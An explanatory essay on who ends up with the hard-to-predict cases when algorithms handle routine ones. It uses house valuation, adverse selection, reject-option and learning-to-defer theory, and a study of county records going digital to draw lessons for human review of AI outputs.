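# Who gets the hard cases when algorithms predict: evidence from housing and other fields, and what it means for human review of AI outputs

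## How people end up with the hard cases

Automated valuation uses a statistical model to estimate a house's sale price from data, without a visit. A familiar American example is the Zestimate. According to *What is a Zestimate?*, the property website Zillow publishes one for more than 110 million homes. Corporate landlords and companies that buy houses to resell them use similar models.

A model like this can put a sensible price on a three-bedroom house in a suburb where dozens of similar houses have sold. It has much less to go on with a converted church, or with a farmhouse whose owner added two rooms and never told the county. A person usually has to decide what to pay for properties like these. This arrangement is good if people are good at pricing the houses that models get wrong, but worse if people handle those houses only because nobody found a way to automate them.

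The same question comes up wherever software handles the routine cases and people get the rest, such as when staff check the AI answers that a model marks as uncertain. Houses are a convenient place to start because mistakes can be measured in dollars and it is fairly easy to list what is missing from the data on a house.

### What the records leave out

The Zestimate comes from a neural network, a model that learns patterns from many past examples. Its inputs include county and tax-assessor records, listings from estate agents' shared databases, and details that homeowners submit. These are recorded features, meaning facts about an item that are in the data available to a model. Unrecorded features are facts that people can learn only by examining the item. The economist Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, gives bathroom tile work, sunlight in a yard and neighbourhood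 noise as examples. Zillow warns owners that its estimate does not reflect additions and remodels they have not reported.

At its best, such a model gives each house the average value of all houses with the same recorded features. Suppose a hundred houses have identical records, but the owners of fifty have renovated the interior without reporting it. The renovated houses are worth $340,000 each and the others $260,000. The best possible estimate from the records is $300,000 for all hundred, so the prediction error, the gap between the estimate and the true value, is $40,000 for every house. The model underpredicts the renovated houses and overpredicts the rest. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the data separates the two groups.

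More data would help, and some companies collect it. Opendoor is an iBuyer, a company that makes quick cash offers for houses based on an automated valuation, then resells them. *Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in much the same sense. Opendoor's *Frequently asked questions* describes an assessment by phone app in which the seller spends about 20 minutes photographing the rooms and nobody from the company visits. This adds the tile work to the data, but probably not the noise.

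Zillow's own error figures give a rough idea of how much it matters that someone has seen the house. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (2026), a guide for home sellers in Naperville, Illinois, reproduces the national median errors from August 2026, which were 1.78 percent for homes on the market and 7.20 percent for homes off it. For a home on the market, the model's inputs include the asking price and the listing description, which normally come from people who have been inside. The comparison is loose because homes that come up for sale may differ from homes that don't, but the asking price probably explains much of the gap.

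A visit does not correct every prediction error, though. Sale prices also vary with negotiation and changes in the market, as Zillow points out, and a visitor cannot foresee those. People also make their own errors. In one of Raymond's examples, a buyer may overvalue a swimming pool in warm weather. So a case that is hard for the model may be easy for a person or hard for everyone. The visitor does better than the model only when the extra information removes more error than the visitor's own mistakes add.

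### Three routes to a hard case

People may end up with the hard cases through specialisation, which means choosing to move to the items on which they have an advantage over the model. Raymond divides the firms that buy houses as investments into algorithmic investors, which use machine learning to choose and price houses, and human investors, which show no sign of doing so. Amherst Residential, an algorithmic investor, reported in 2016 that its software evaluated roughly 500 new listings a day and gave its buyers a ranked list each morning. Myers House Buyers, a human investor in Georgia, employs specialists who go to open houses and talk to local business owners. A firm like Myers has an obvious reason to leave the standard houses to Amherst and look for the ones whose records mislead. Raymond found that human investors did shift toward hard-to-predict houses after counties digitised their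 records and algorithmic investors arrived.

People may also get the cases a rival has declined. Opendoor says its usual reasons for making no offer include that the home is manufactured, sits on large acreage, needs extensive structural work or, in some markets, was built before 1930. The owner of a 1915 house with a failing foundation has to find another buyer, who might be a builder who knows old foundations or just the only bidder. Similarly, when Zillow publishes no estimate because the data are incomplete or the result would be too uncertain, the owner has to ask an agent or an appraiser, or guess.

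A rule can also assign the hard cases to people. In triage, a model settles some items itself (the accepted items), which no person looks at, and sends the others to a person (the referred items).

Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, has them submit applications through its software, Desktop Underwriter. Under Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-10, Value Acceptance* (2026), the software can let a lender skip the appraisal, and Fannie Mae then accepts the lender's own estimate of the value rather than replacing it with one from the software. This generally requires an earlier appraisal of the same house in Fannie Mae's database, and one flagged for overvaluation doesn't count. Manufactured homes, co-ops, buildings with two to four units and leasehold properties all go to an appraiser. So does any house with a price or estimated value of $1,000,000 or more. Such a house may be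 easy to value if it is in a uniform development, but a mistake on it would cost more.

Most purchases still involve an appraiser. *Appraisals in 2026*, a bulletin from the appraisers' professional body, the Appraisal Institute (2026), reports that appraisal waivers made up 11.4 percent of Fannie Mae's purchase loans in February 2026 and 19.9 percent of those at Freddie Mac, the other big mortgage buyer. For refinancings with no cash taken out, the share was above 47 percent at both. The boundary between accepted and referred houses also changes over time. In August the Appraisal Institute (2026) reported that waivers on higher-leverage loans, where the debt is large relative to the house's value, had risen from about 2 percent to about 9 percent in the year to March.

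### Why the route matters

All three routes look alike from the outside because software ends up with the ordinary houses and people with the odd ones. Only specialisation implies that the people are good at judging the odd ones, since an investor who keeps choosing strange houses and misjudging them eventually runs out of money. Some investors overrate themselves, so the inference is safer for firms that have lasted. The buyer of a house that Opendoor declined may need no skill, because without an apparent rival they can bid very low, which leaves room for large errors in valuing the house. Triage is even weaker evidence of skill. Whoever wrote the rule may have known that the model does badly on manufactured homes, but whether appraisers do well on them has to be measured separately.

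The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem early, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with process plants and flight decks in mind. She wrote that a designer may regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, yet still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them.

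Bainbridge also gave reasons to expect people to do the difficult parts of a job worse once the easy parts are automated. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic system may perform like an inexperienced one when they have to take over. Operators who run a plant by hand know its current state, and some would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it. Someone who steps in during an emergency lacks that knowledge, and emergencies call for more skill than average, since something has usually gone wrong already.

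Bainbridge argues that even monitoring takes skill, because the person watching a complex process has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Four decades later, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point, that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and could not take over if they had to. An appraiser who sees only converted churches might likewise lose the feel for ordinary local prices needed to value one. This extrapolation is plausible, but evidence from control rooms cannot show whether it holds for appraisers.

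### Adverse selection and its conditions

Adverse selection is a loss that arises because the other side knows more about the item and accepts an offer mostly when the item is worth less than it looks. People sometimes use the term more loosely for any set of bad leftovers. The classic account is economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes its title from American slang for bad cars. The owner of a used car knows how good it is but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so most of the cars sold are lemons.

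Akerlof's worked example shows that this can stop trade entirely. One group owns all the cars. Their quality, *x*, runs evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner values a car at *x*. The other group has no cars and values each one at 3*x*/2, so every car could be sold at a price that suits both sides. But the buyers cannot tell the cars apart and have to offer a single price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will accept. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, so the average car is worth 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars still on offer then drop out, and in the end no cars are sold.

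Akerlof then considers what happens if owners, like buyers, know only that the average quality is 1. Owners will sell for anything above 1, buyers will pay up to 3/2, and trade goes ahead. In this example, uncertainty about quality prevents trade only when one side knows more than the other. Adverse selection also requires that the informed side be free to refuse a trade. An insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes ties it to the customer's "freedom to buy or not to buy".

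Both conditions hold when a company uses a model to make offers on houses. If an algorithmic investor offers $300,000 for each of the hundred houses with identical records, the owners of the fifty renovated houses refuse. The other fifty accept, and the investor pays $300,000 each for houses worth $260,000. The model's errors average zero across all hundred houses, but the investor loses money on every purchase. Raymond identifies this as a risk for algorithmic investors, who lack some of the information about quality that people on the spot have.

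It also gives specialists an opportunity. In Akerlof's account, someone who can tell good cars from bad and guarantee their quality may earn as much as the difference between what owners will accept and what buyers will pay. A human investor who walks through the renovated houses and offers $320,000 does much the same.

Mortgage lenders can also select adversely. A lender may know something about a house that is not in Fannie Mae's data, and it can choose whether to use an appraisal waiver. It could use waivers for the houses it suspects are worth less than the paperwork suggests and order appraisals for the others. Fannie Mae forbids this, reserves the right to monitor lenders for it, and requires an appraisal whenever a lender has information suggesting that one is warranted.

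A medical scan or an AI-written answer cannot refuse an offer. When a triage rule refers one to a reviewer, no better-informed party has picked it out to profit from the reviewer's ignorance. The reviewer may still face a difficult pile and do badly on it, but the causes lie elsewhere, and a remedy against better-informed sellers would not touch them. (Where an interested person stands behind the item, such as a loan applicant who knows the figures are false, adverse selection can come back.)

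### Shared errors, and what evidence could settle

The larger worry for review is shared errors, mistakes that the person and the model make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose a model gets 10 items in 100 wrong, and so does the reviewer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one item, and the reviewer can correct the other nine of the model's mistakes. If they are both wrong on six, the reviewer can correct only four, even though each is as accurate as before. This could happen with houses, because appraisers rely heavily on recent sales of comparable homes, as Raymond notes, and a model also learns from past sales. Where those sales are few or misleading, both can misjudge the same house.

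Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. Theory can show which items should go to people under stated assumptions, but not whether any real workplace meets those assumptions. A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, can show that the arrival of algorithms caused people to buy different houses. It is weaker on why they did so and whether they chose well. Observation of companies and professions can show who made or lost money, but there is usually more than one possible explanation. Randomized trials can show whether a triage rule improved results where it was tried, but they test the model, the people and the rule together. To measure shared errors, researchers need the person and the model to judge the same items separately, and a true answer to check both against. To find errors in items accepted without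 human review, somebody has to go back and review them, which is the work that triage saves.

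## Theory: which items go to people and which to machines

Raymond describes the difference between human and algorithmic investors with a small model. If *x* stands for a house's recorded features and *z* for its unrecorded ones, its true value is

*Y* = *f*(*x*, *z*) + *e*

Here *f*(*x*, *z*) is the best estimate anyone could make if they knew all the features and weighed them correctly. The term *e* is noise that averages zero and is independent of the features, so even a perfect inspection would not help predict it.

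An algorithmic investor has only *x*, so its best prediction is the average of *f* over all houses with the same records:

*m*(*x*) = E[*f*(*x*, *z*) | *x*]

A human investor sees both *x* and *z* and predicts *f*(*x*, *z*) + *D*, where *D* is the person's bias on that house. Raymond includes *D* because people weighing many things at once tend to fall back on rules of thumb. A buyer weighing a new kitchen against a roof that needs replacing may just go by the kitchen. Doctors predicting heart attacks do something similar when they give too much weight to chest pain.

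Subtracting the person's prediction from the model's gives the gap between them:

*m*(*x*) − [*f*(*x*, *z*) + *D*] = [*m*(*x*) − *f*(*x*, *z*)] − *D*

The bracket on the right is the model's error from lacking *z*, and *D* is the error the person makes even with *z*. Ignoring noise, suppose one of the renovated houses from the earlier example is worth $340,000, while the records suggest $300,000. If a visitor values it at $330,000, *D* is −$10,000. The model's figure is then $30,000 below the visitor's, because the model is $40,000 too low and the visitor is $10,000 too low.

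The gap does not show which estimate is closer to the truth. If the visitor also says $300,000, the gap is zero, though both estimates are $40,000 too low. If the visitor says $380,000, the gap is $80,000, and each estimate is still off by $40,000.

Raymond argues that both terms must matter. If people had extra information and made no systematic errors, algorithmic investors would have had no reason to enter the market, but if people made such errors and had no extra information, algorithmic investors would have driven them out. Both kinds of investor stayed active in the counties Raymond studied, so each presumably does better on some houses. This does not strictly follow, because software that screens hundreds of listings a day can be profitable even if it is slightly worse than a person on every one of them. Still, the argument implies that human investors should specialise in houses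 whose records contain little information, just as people in a 1951 model by the economist Roy choose the work where their comparative advantage earns them the most.

### What makes a house hard to predict

To compare accuracy, square each party's error and average it over all the houses with the same records. The model's error is *Y* − *m*(*x*), which is the same as [*f*(*x*, *z*) − *m*(*x*)] + *e*. Because *e* is independent of the features, the two parts do not interact on average, and the squares simply add up:

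Model's expected squared error = Var(*f* | *x*) + Var(*e*)

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Var(*f* | *x*) is large when houses with identical records differ a lot in ways a visitor could see. A person who sees *z* can reduce this part, but nobody can reduce Var(*e*).

The same steps give the person's expected squared error, which is E[*D*² | *x*] + Var(*e*). The noise term Var(*e*) is in both errors, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. The person is more accurate than the model when the average of *D*² is smaller than Var(*f* | *x*), that is, when the person's own mistakes are smaller than the differences missing from the records.

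Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. They mainly study what an AI system adds to a person's knowledge, but the definition also applies to what a person adds to an AI system's knowledge. Under squared error, the value of learning *z* for someone who already has *x* equals Var(*f* | *x*). This value is an upper limit, from which Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for imperfect use of the information. For a person who takes over from the model, that penalty is the average of *D*².

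The two parts of the model's error can add up to the same total for two types of house and still call for opposite decisions. The table below gives values in thousands of dollars and squared errors in thousands of dollars squared. The person's bias is typically 15 for both types of house, so its square adds 225 to the noise.

| Type of house | Differences a visitor can see | Noise | Model's squared error | Person's squared error |
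|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban house with unreported renovations | 1,600 | 100 | 1,700 | 325 |
| Holiday home with few bidders | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,825 |

The model's price estimates are typically off by about $41,000 for both the suburban houses and the holiday homes. A person who visits the suburban houses cuts that error to about $18,000. Visiting the holiday homes doesn't improve the estimate, and the visitor is off by about $43,000, because the price depends mostly on which buyers happen to turn up that month.

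Unlike this example, Raymond's model treats the noise as independent of the features, so the noise is equally large for every type of house. Under that assumption, a house that is harder for the model always has more that a visitor could see but the data don't record. The person may still do worse on it, though, because *D* can grow as well. A converted church has more unrecorded features than a suburban house, but fewer similar sales to show what those features are worth.

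Real models also err because Raymond's *m*(*x*) is the true average for houses with given records, and a company can only estimate that average from past sales. If only three converted churches have ever sold in a county, the estimate for them may be badly off. More sales would reduce this error, and an appraiser who has worked in other counties might also reduce it, even without visiting the house.

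So "hard for the model" does not imply "better left to a person", even when the person can see more.

### When the owner can refuse

Raymond's equations leave out adverse selection. An example with three houses shows how it would affect who buys what.

Three houses have identical records but are worth $180,000, $200,000 and $220,000. Each owner knows what their house is worth and would give up $15,000 for a quick sale, so the owners will accept as little as $165,000, $185,000 and $205,000. Several algorithmic buyers see only the records, and competition pushes their offers up until the buyers just break even.

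If a buyer offers 200, the average value of the three houses, the owner of the best house turns it down, and the buyer pays 200 each for two houses worth 190 on average. To get the best house as well, the buyer would have to offer 205, which is 5 more than the three are worth on average. An offer of 190 attracts the owners of the 180 and 200 houses, which are worth 190 on average, so the buyer breaks even and the offer settles there. A buyer could also break even by offering 180 and getting only the worst house, but a rival could then offer 186, buy two houses and make an average of 4 on each. That leaves the 220 house to buyers who inspect, and they can pay anything from 205 to 220 for it.

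Now suppose the values are 195, 200 and 205, and the owners will accept 180, 185 and 190. An offer of 200 attracts all three and breaks even, so the algorithmic buyers can buy every house.

The average is 200 in both cases, and only the spread differs. If the best and worst houses each differ from the middle one by *s*, algorithmic buyers can buy all three as long as *s* is no more than 15, the amount owners will give up for speed. When *s* is between 15 and 30, they lose the best house. Beyond 30, they also lose the middle one and buy only the worst, at what it is worth. This is Akerlof's unravelling again, except that some trade continues because owners value speed.

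Algorithmic buyers therefore have good reason to stick to predictable houses, or to make houses more predictable by collecting data, as Opendoor does with its photographs. But differences between houses hurt the buyer only if the owner knows about them, as in Akerlof's example. So an algorithmic buyer may make large errors on the holiday homes and still break even, if it buys enough of them for the errors to cancel out.

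People end up with the houses the model underprices, rather than a random set of unusual houses. In the first case, the model predicts 200 for all three houses, so it is off by 20 on both the house worth 180 and the one worth 220. Only the 220 house, which the model underpredicts, goes to a buyer who inspects, while the company using the model gets the 180 house, which the model overpredicts. This difference would not show up in a study that measured only the size of the prediction errors. In Raymond's data, human investors do move toward the underpredicted houses and away from the overpredicted ones.

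That pattern fits adverse selection, but it could also arise without informed sellers. Suppose the owners don't know what their houses are worth and take the highest bid. A rival bidder learns the true values by inspecting and needs a margin of 15 on each purchase to cover the cost of the inspection, so it can bid up to 165, 185 and 205. These are the same three figures as before, so the result is the same. The algorithmic buyers offer 190, win the houses worth 180 and 200, and lose the one worth 220. Economists call this the winner's curse, because a buyer who knows less than the other bidders wins mostly when it has bid too much. A researcher cannot tell from the list of houses each side bought whether the sellers or the rival bidders had the better information.

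### The reject option

In triage, no owner can refuse, and the rule assigns items using only their recorded features. If the three houses were in a triage queue, the rule would have to treat them alike because their records are identical. The reviewers would get all three or none, so they could not end up with just the 220 house or just the 180 house.

The theory of such rules began with machines that recognise patterns. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that may decline to answer, an ability engineers call the reject option. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, restate the rule in modern form. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *c*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the system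 should reject the item when *p* is at or below 1 − *c*. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it answers only when *p* is above 80 percent.

Cheng and colleagues extend the rule to numerical predictions such as prices. Under squared error, the best system makes no prediction when the variance of *Y* given *x* exceeds the penalty for rejecting. In Raymond's terms that variance is Var(*f* | *x*) + Var(*e*), so the rule depends only on the total. With a penalty of 1,000, it would refer both the renovated suburban houses and the holiday homes, which each have a total variance of 1,700.

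The problem arises from treating the cost of referring a house as fixed. Cheng and colleagues allow the cost to differ from item to item, so the designer can set it to the reviewer's own expected squared error, which is 325 for the suburban houses and 1,825 for the holiday homes. The rule then refers the suburban houses to the reviewer and leaves the holiday homes to the model.

Chow's rule also needs correct probability estimates to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this using satellite-style images from several sensors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item instead.

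Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks the more basic question of whether the accepted items get more accurate as the confidence threshold rises. They do if and only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than everything above it. Doku tested this on film recommendations, online shopping and clinical records. Where the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new user who had rated few films, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold. Where the world had changed since the data were collected, confidence based on the number of past observations worked no better than rejecting items at random. Measures that took account of recent data, or of disagreement among several models, closed much, but not all, of the gap.

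In housing, for example, a model may have thousands of sales from a town and assign high confidence to its prices there, even though nearly all of those sales took place before the main employer closed. A rule based on the amount of data would accept the model's prices for the houses that most need review.

Doku also trained a second model to recognise the cases that the first one got badly wrong. On the training data, it ranked a badly predicted case above an ordinary one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That fell to about 62 percent on data from changed conditions. Which cases are hard depends partly on the model and the period, so a company that learns to spot hard cases in one year's data may fail to spot them the following year.

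### Referring items where the person helps most

When a model declines to answer, somebody else has to. Methods for *learning to defer* take into account how well that person does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule refers an item if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. Chow's reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which referring carries the same penalty for every item.

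The expert in their setup may have information that the model lacks, such as the *z* in Raymond's equations. The rule lacks it too, so it uses the expert's average accuracy on items with the same recorded features. This average can be estimated from past cases that the expert judged, but somebody has to collect them.

Suppose a workplace has 100 items of type A, 100 of type B, and a reviewer with time for 100 items. On type A, the model is wrong on 30 percent of items and the reviewer on 35 percent. On type B, the model is wrong on 10 percent and the reviewer on 2 percent.

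Without review, the model makes 30 errors on type A and 10 on type B, for a total of 40. A rule that refers the items on which the model is least certain sends all of type A to the reviewer, who makes 35 errors on them. The total rises to 45, which is worse than having no reviewer. A rule that compares the model with the reviewer sends type B instead, and the total falls to 32. Human time is therefore better spent on type B, even though the model is right on 90% of those items.

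Uncertainty can still be useful. If the reviewer erred on 5 percent of every type of item, the reviewer would improve most on the model where the model erred most, and the two rules would rank the items identically. They also agree if the reviewer errs somewhat more on items that are hard for the model, as long as the reviewer's error rate rises more slowly than the model's. The rankings differ when both error rates rise and the reviewer's rises faster, as it does between B and A. How often that happens has to be measured, and it is closely tied to shared errors.

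Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, compared the rules on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for damage caused by diabetes. Several doctors working alone had graded each photograph, and doctors had also agreed on a final grade after discussion, which the researchers treated as correct. Doctors were wrong about 5.5 percent of the time, and an algorithm used on every photograph was wrong about 4 percent of the time. Dividing the photographs between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5 percent.

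To divide the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm, Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the algorithm's. They ranked the photographs by the difference and gave the algorithm those where its predicted advantage was largest. This beat both the doctors and the algorithm working by themselves. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both, but by less. Ranking by the actual difference in error rates, which nobody would know in advance, did much better than either method. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on knowing where the doctors were strong, which the networks could only partly predict.

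Doctors had the lower error rate on only about 5 percent of the photographs. An average that favours the algorithm can hide both this small group and a large group that is safe to automate. Raghu and colleagues found that the algorithm made no errors on the 44 percent of photographs ranked most suitable for it. Even an organisation that regards a machine's error as far worse than a doctor's could leave those photographs to the algorithm.

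These results come from rearranging grades that doctors had already given. None of the doctors graded only referred photographs, so the study could not detect how doing so would affect their attention or skill. It also measures accuracy as agreement with a panel of doctors, so it would miss any mistake that the whole panel made.

Mozannar and Sontag add that a model trained to complement the expert can be better than one trained alone. In one of their examples, the items come from two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one, which is too complicated for a simple model. A model trained alone on both groups probably fits neither. If the larger group is left to the expert, the model can fit the smaller one well. But such a model depends on its expert. If the expert retires and the replacement is weaker on the larger group, the model won't have been trained to handle those items.

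The best rule can look perverse to an outsider. In the example with types A and B, 2 percent of the items that a reviewer sees end up wrong, compared with 30 percent of the items that nobody sees. Sending type A to this reviewer would produce even more errors, but leaving it unreviewed is hardly satisfactory either. The workplace could look for better reviewers, collect more data on type A, or give no answer, as Zillow does when it publishes no estimate for a house. Chow's original rule is the right one for deciding when to give no answer, since there are no reviewer errors to count.

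### When reviewers have limited time

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for each rejection, which many organisations would struggle to set. They are more likely to know that their team can handle, say, 500 items a day. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses versions that don't need this penalty, for example by setting a target error rate and having the model answer as many items as it can without exceeding that rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with the case where the limit is how quickly people can process the referred items. In 1957, Chow had already worked out the best rule under a cap on rejections.

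*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding rule for a system that can ask an expert about a limited share of items. The system estimates how much the expert's input would reduce the expected loss on each item, and refers the items with the largest reductions first until it reaches the limit. It does not refer items where the expert's input would increase the expected loss, even if it could ask about more.

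Suppose the earlier example also includes 100 items of a type C, with the model wrong on 20 percent and the reviewer on 15 percent. A reviewer with time for 100 items should take all of type B, where each referral prevents 0.08 errors on average. With time for 200, the reviewer should also take type C, where each referral prevents 0.05. Even with time for 300, the reviewer should leave type A to the model. Ranking items by the model's uncertainty would instead send the reviewer type A first, then C, then B.

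The ranking uses expected loss, so it can account for what a mistake costs. A reviewer who lowers the error rate by one point on houses worth $2 million may save more money than one who lowers it by four points on houses worth $200,000. This supports Fannie Mae's rule of sending the most expensive houses to appraisers only if the appraisers improve on the model's estimates for those houses.

Reviewers can also use their time to look more closely at fewer items. Raghu and colleagues let the human error rate depend on the effort spent on each item, which might mean minutes or the number of doctors who look at it. If the algorithm takes half the photographs, two doctors instead of one can look at each of the others without adding to the total workload. Part of the gain in their study came from reallocating effort in this way. The conclusion about type A therefore also depends on how long reviewers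 spend on each item. A reviewer who errs 35 percent of the time after a quick look might err 20 percent of the time after an hour, and type A would then be worth referring if the hour could not do more good elsewhere.

All these rules rely on estimates of how often the expert is right about each kind of item, and producing those estimates also takes expert time. The usual training methods need every expert's answer on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that consults at most one expert per example and chooses examples where the answer is most likely to change the referral rule. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40 percent of the consultations. The experts can be people or larger AI models. The method saves expert time only during training, so it doesn't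 reduce reviewers' workload once the system is in use.

Giving the whole decision to either a person or a machine may waste information that only the other has. Pugnana and colleagues give an example in which a patient has one of four conditions. The model's data narrow the four to two, and a different fact known to the doctor also narrows them to two. Either one alone is right half the time, and so is any rule that picks one of them to decide. Together, the two facts always identify the condition. In such cases the doctor should supply the missing fact, such as something the patient said, and let the model combine it with the rest. For a house, this would mean asking the visitor about the state of the roof instead of asking for a price.

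People who combine their own information with an AI's advice can make mistakes by counting the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI recommendation as independent of their own information when the two partly overlap. A doctor might add a worrying test result to an AI's warning without realising that the warning was based on that result. In their model, a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse when the overlap is moderate, so withholding its advice would be better. A stronger system can help despite the double counting. If the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the better option in the model.

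## A natural experiment: county property records go digital

Comparing towns with and without algorithmic investors cannot show what the investors caused, because they may have chosen places where prices were already rising or where human investors were already changing what they bought. Ideally, a researcher would let algorithms into a randomly chosen half of counties. Raymond could not do that, but county governments in the American Southeast did something similar by accident when they digitized their paper property records.

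County offices in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee hold the deeds and tax records for every house, and for a long time they kept them in paper books and on microfilm. Anyone could look up a house in person, but nobody could train a model on records in that form. The counties later put their records online, partly because of a federal push for open government. Each county had to get legal permission, set up a database and scan thousands of documents, so they finished in different years. Raymond established the dates by interviewing county officials and checking old copies of county websites.

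According to Raymond's July 2024 draft of the study, digitization let investors see new sales online immediately, get past sales in bulk to train models, and avoid copying out the number of bedrooms by hand. Officials and investors could already get most of this information before, but only slowly and one house at a time.

The study covers 6.7 million sales of single-family houses in 400 counties between 2009 and 2021, excluding foreclosures and sales between relatives. People who meant to live in the house made 89 percent of the purchases, human investors about 9 percent, and algorithmic investors just under 2 percent. The study is still a working paper, according to Raymond's CV (2026). Some figures in the August 2025 version differ a lot from those in the 2024 draft.

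### Comparing changes instead of counties

The method is difference-in-differences. Suppose algorithmic investors buy 0.1 percent of the houses sold in county A in 2011. The county digitises in 2012, and by 2013 their share is 2.3 percent. County B doesn't digitise until 2017, and their share there rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent over the same two years. The rise is 2.2 percentage points in A and 0.3 in B. B's rise is an estimate of how much the share in A would have risen without digitisation, perhaps because credit was cheap. Subtracting it from A's rise gives an estimated effect of 1.9 points.

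The two counties don't have to be alike, because the method compares changes, not levels. But it does assume that A's share would have risen by the same 0.3 points without digitisation. Nobody can observe that, though evidence can make it more or less believable.

One check is whether the counties that digitised early were unusual. They were somewhat larger, but a county with a population one standard deviation above average was only 4.5 percentage points more likely to digitise early. Another check is whether differences appeared before digitisation. Raymond found earlier gaps of at most 0.3 points in the algorithmic investors' share, compared with an eventual effect of about 2 points.

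Because counties digitised at different times, the traditional version of the method sometimes compares a county with one that is still changing after its own digitisation, which is a poor comparison. Newer versions compare each county only with counties that have not yet digitised. The estimated effect on the algorithmic investors' share is 0.9 percentage points with the traditional version and between 1.4 and 2.0 with the newer ones.

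A county might also digitise its records because of something that attracts investors anyway. If a car factory opens, for example, the local government may modernise its offices just as investors start looking for houses to rent to the workers. Raymond addresses this by comparing nearby houses. Counties scanned their records in batches, so for a while some houses on a street were in the database and others weren't. After a county digitised, the chance that an algorithmic investor bought a house rose by about 1.2 percentage points if that house's record was online. For nearby houses still on paper, the data rule out a rise of more than 0.14 points. A new factory is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would be equally close to both groups of houses.

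The comparison would also fail if investors could train a model in one county and use it in another that had not digitised its records. Raymond tested this with a simulated model. Its average error was about $20,000 in the county where it was trained and nearly $80,000 elsewhere, which is probably too large for anyone to rely on the model when buying houses.

### Who counts as an algorithmic investor

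No register shows which investors use algorithms, so Raymond classified them by hand. Raymond matched subsidiaries to their parent companies and removed banks, churches, builders and similar buyers, leaving companies that bought houses to rent out or resell. A company counted as algorithmic if it said publicly that it used automated valuation to buy houses, or if it employed data scientists for that purpose. The evidence came from company filings, news coverage, websites, interviews and LinkedIn staff profiles. Thirty-five firms qualified, and together they bought about 122,000 houses. The largest include Invitation Homes, Progress Residential and Amherst.

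Raymond classified all other investors as human, but checked them less thoroughly. In the July 2024 draft, she examined only firms with at least 80 purchases and assumed that smaller ones relied on human judgment unless something showed otherwise. This was a sensible use of time, since the average human investor buys between one and two houses a year. But it means that a small investor who consults the Zestimate, Zillow's algorithmic estimate of a home's value, before viewing a house is still classified as human.

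As a check, Raymond looked at where the firms bought, because investors who need to see a house should buy near home. Human investors made 35 percent of their purchases in the same zip code as their office and 80 percent in their home state, compared with 3 percent and 21 percent for algorithmic investors. But size could explain much of this difference. The average algorithmic firm bought about 450 houses a year, and any company that large would have to look beyond its own zip code, with or without a model.

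Large firms without models seem to have been rare, though. The 2024 draft describes one, Redbrick Partners, which bought about 1,000 houses over four years in the early 2000s and gave up in 2006 because handling scattered, dissimilar houses cost too much.

The scanning of individual houses' records provides a better check. Within the same neighbourhood and year, an algorithmic investor was 1.5 percentage points more likely to buy a house if its record was online, an 83 percent increase over the average. Human investors were, if anything, slightly less likely to buy one. The 35 algorithmic firms therefore responded to data in a way the human investors did not. If some investors classed as human were also using models, the real difference between people and algorithms is probably larger than the study found.

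People still make the purchases at the algorithmic firms, as they do at Amherst. But according to the 2024 draft, they work from their desks, often in another state, and may never visit the neighbourhood.

### The newcomers did not push people out

Before digitisation, algorithmic investors bought almost nothing in these counties. Their share of all sales reached about 1 percent in the year a county digitised and about 2 percent within three years, which was about 20 percent of all purchases by investors. In 45 percent of the counties, they never became active.

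Raymond concludes that total investment by human investors did not change, but the estimates are less precise than that suggests. Algorithmic investors may prefer counties where every kind of investor is doing well, so simply comparing counties with and without them could mislead. Raymond therefore predicts their arrival from how completely the county's assessors had recorded details such as bedrooms and storeys before digitisation. Good records attract algorithmic investors but shouldn't otherwise affect the housing market. By this method, human investors' share of sales rose by 0.4 percentage points where algorithmic investors arrived, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 1.3, so a large fall in their share is unlikely. The estimate for the number of houses they bought is too uncertain to add much.

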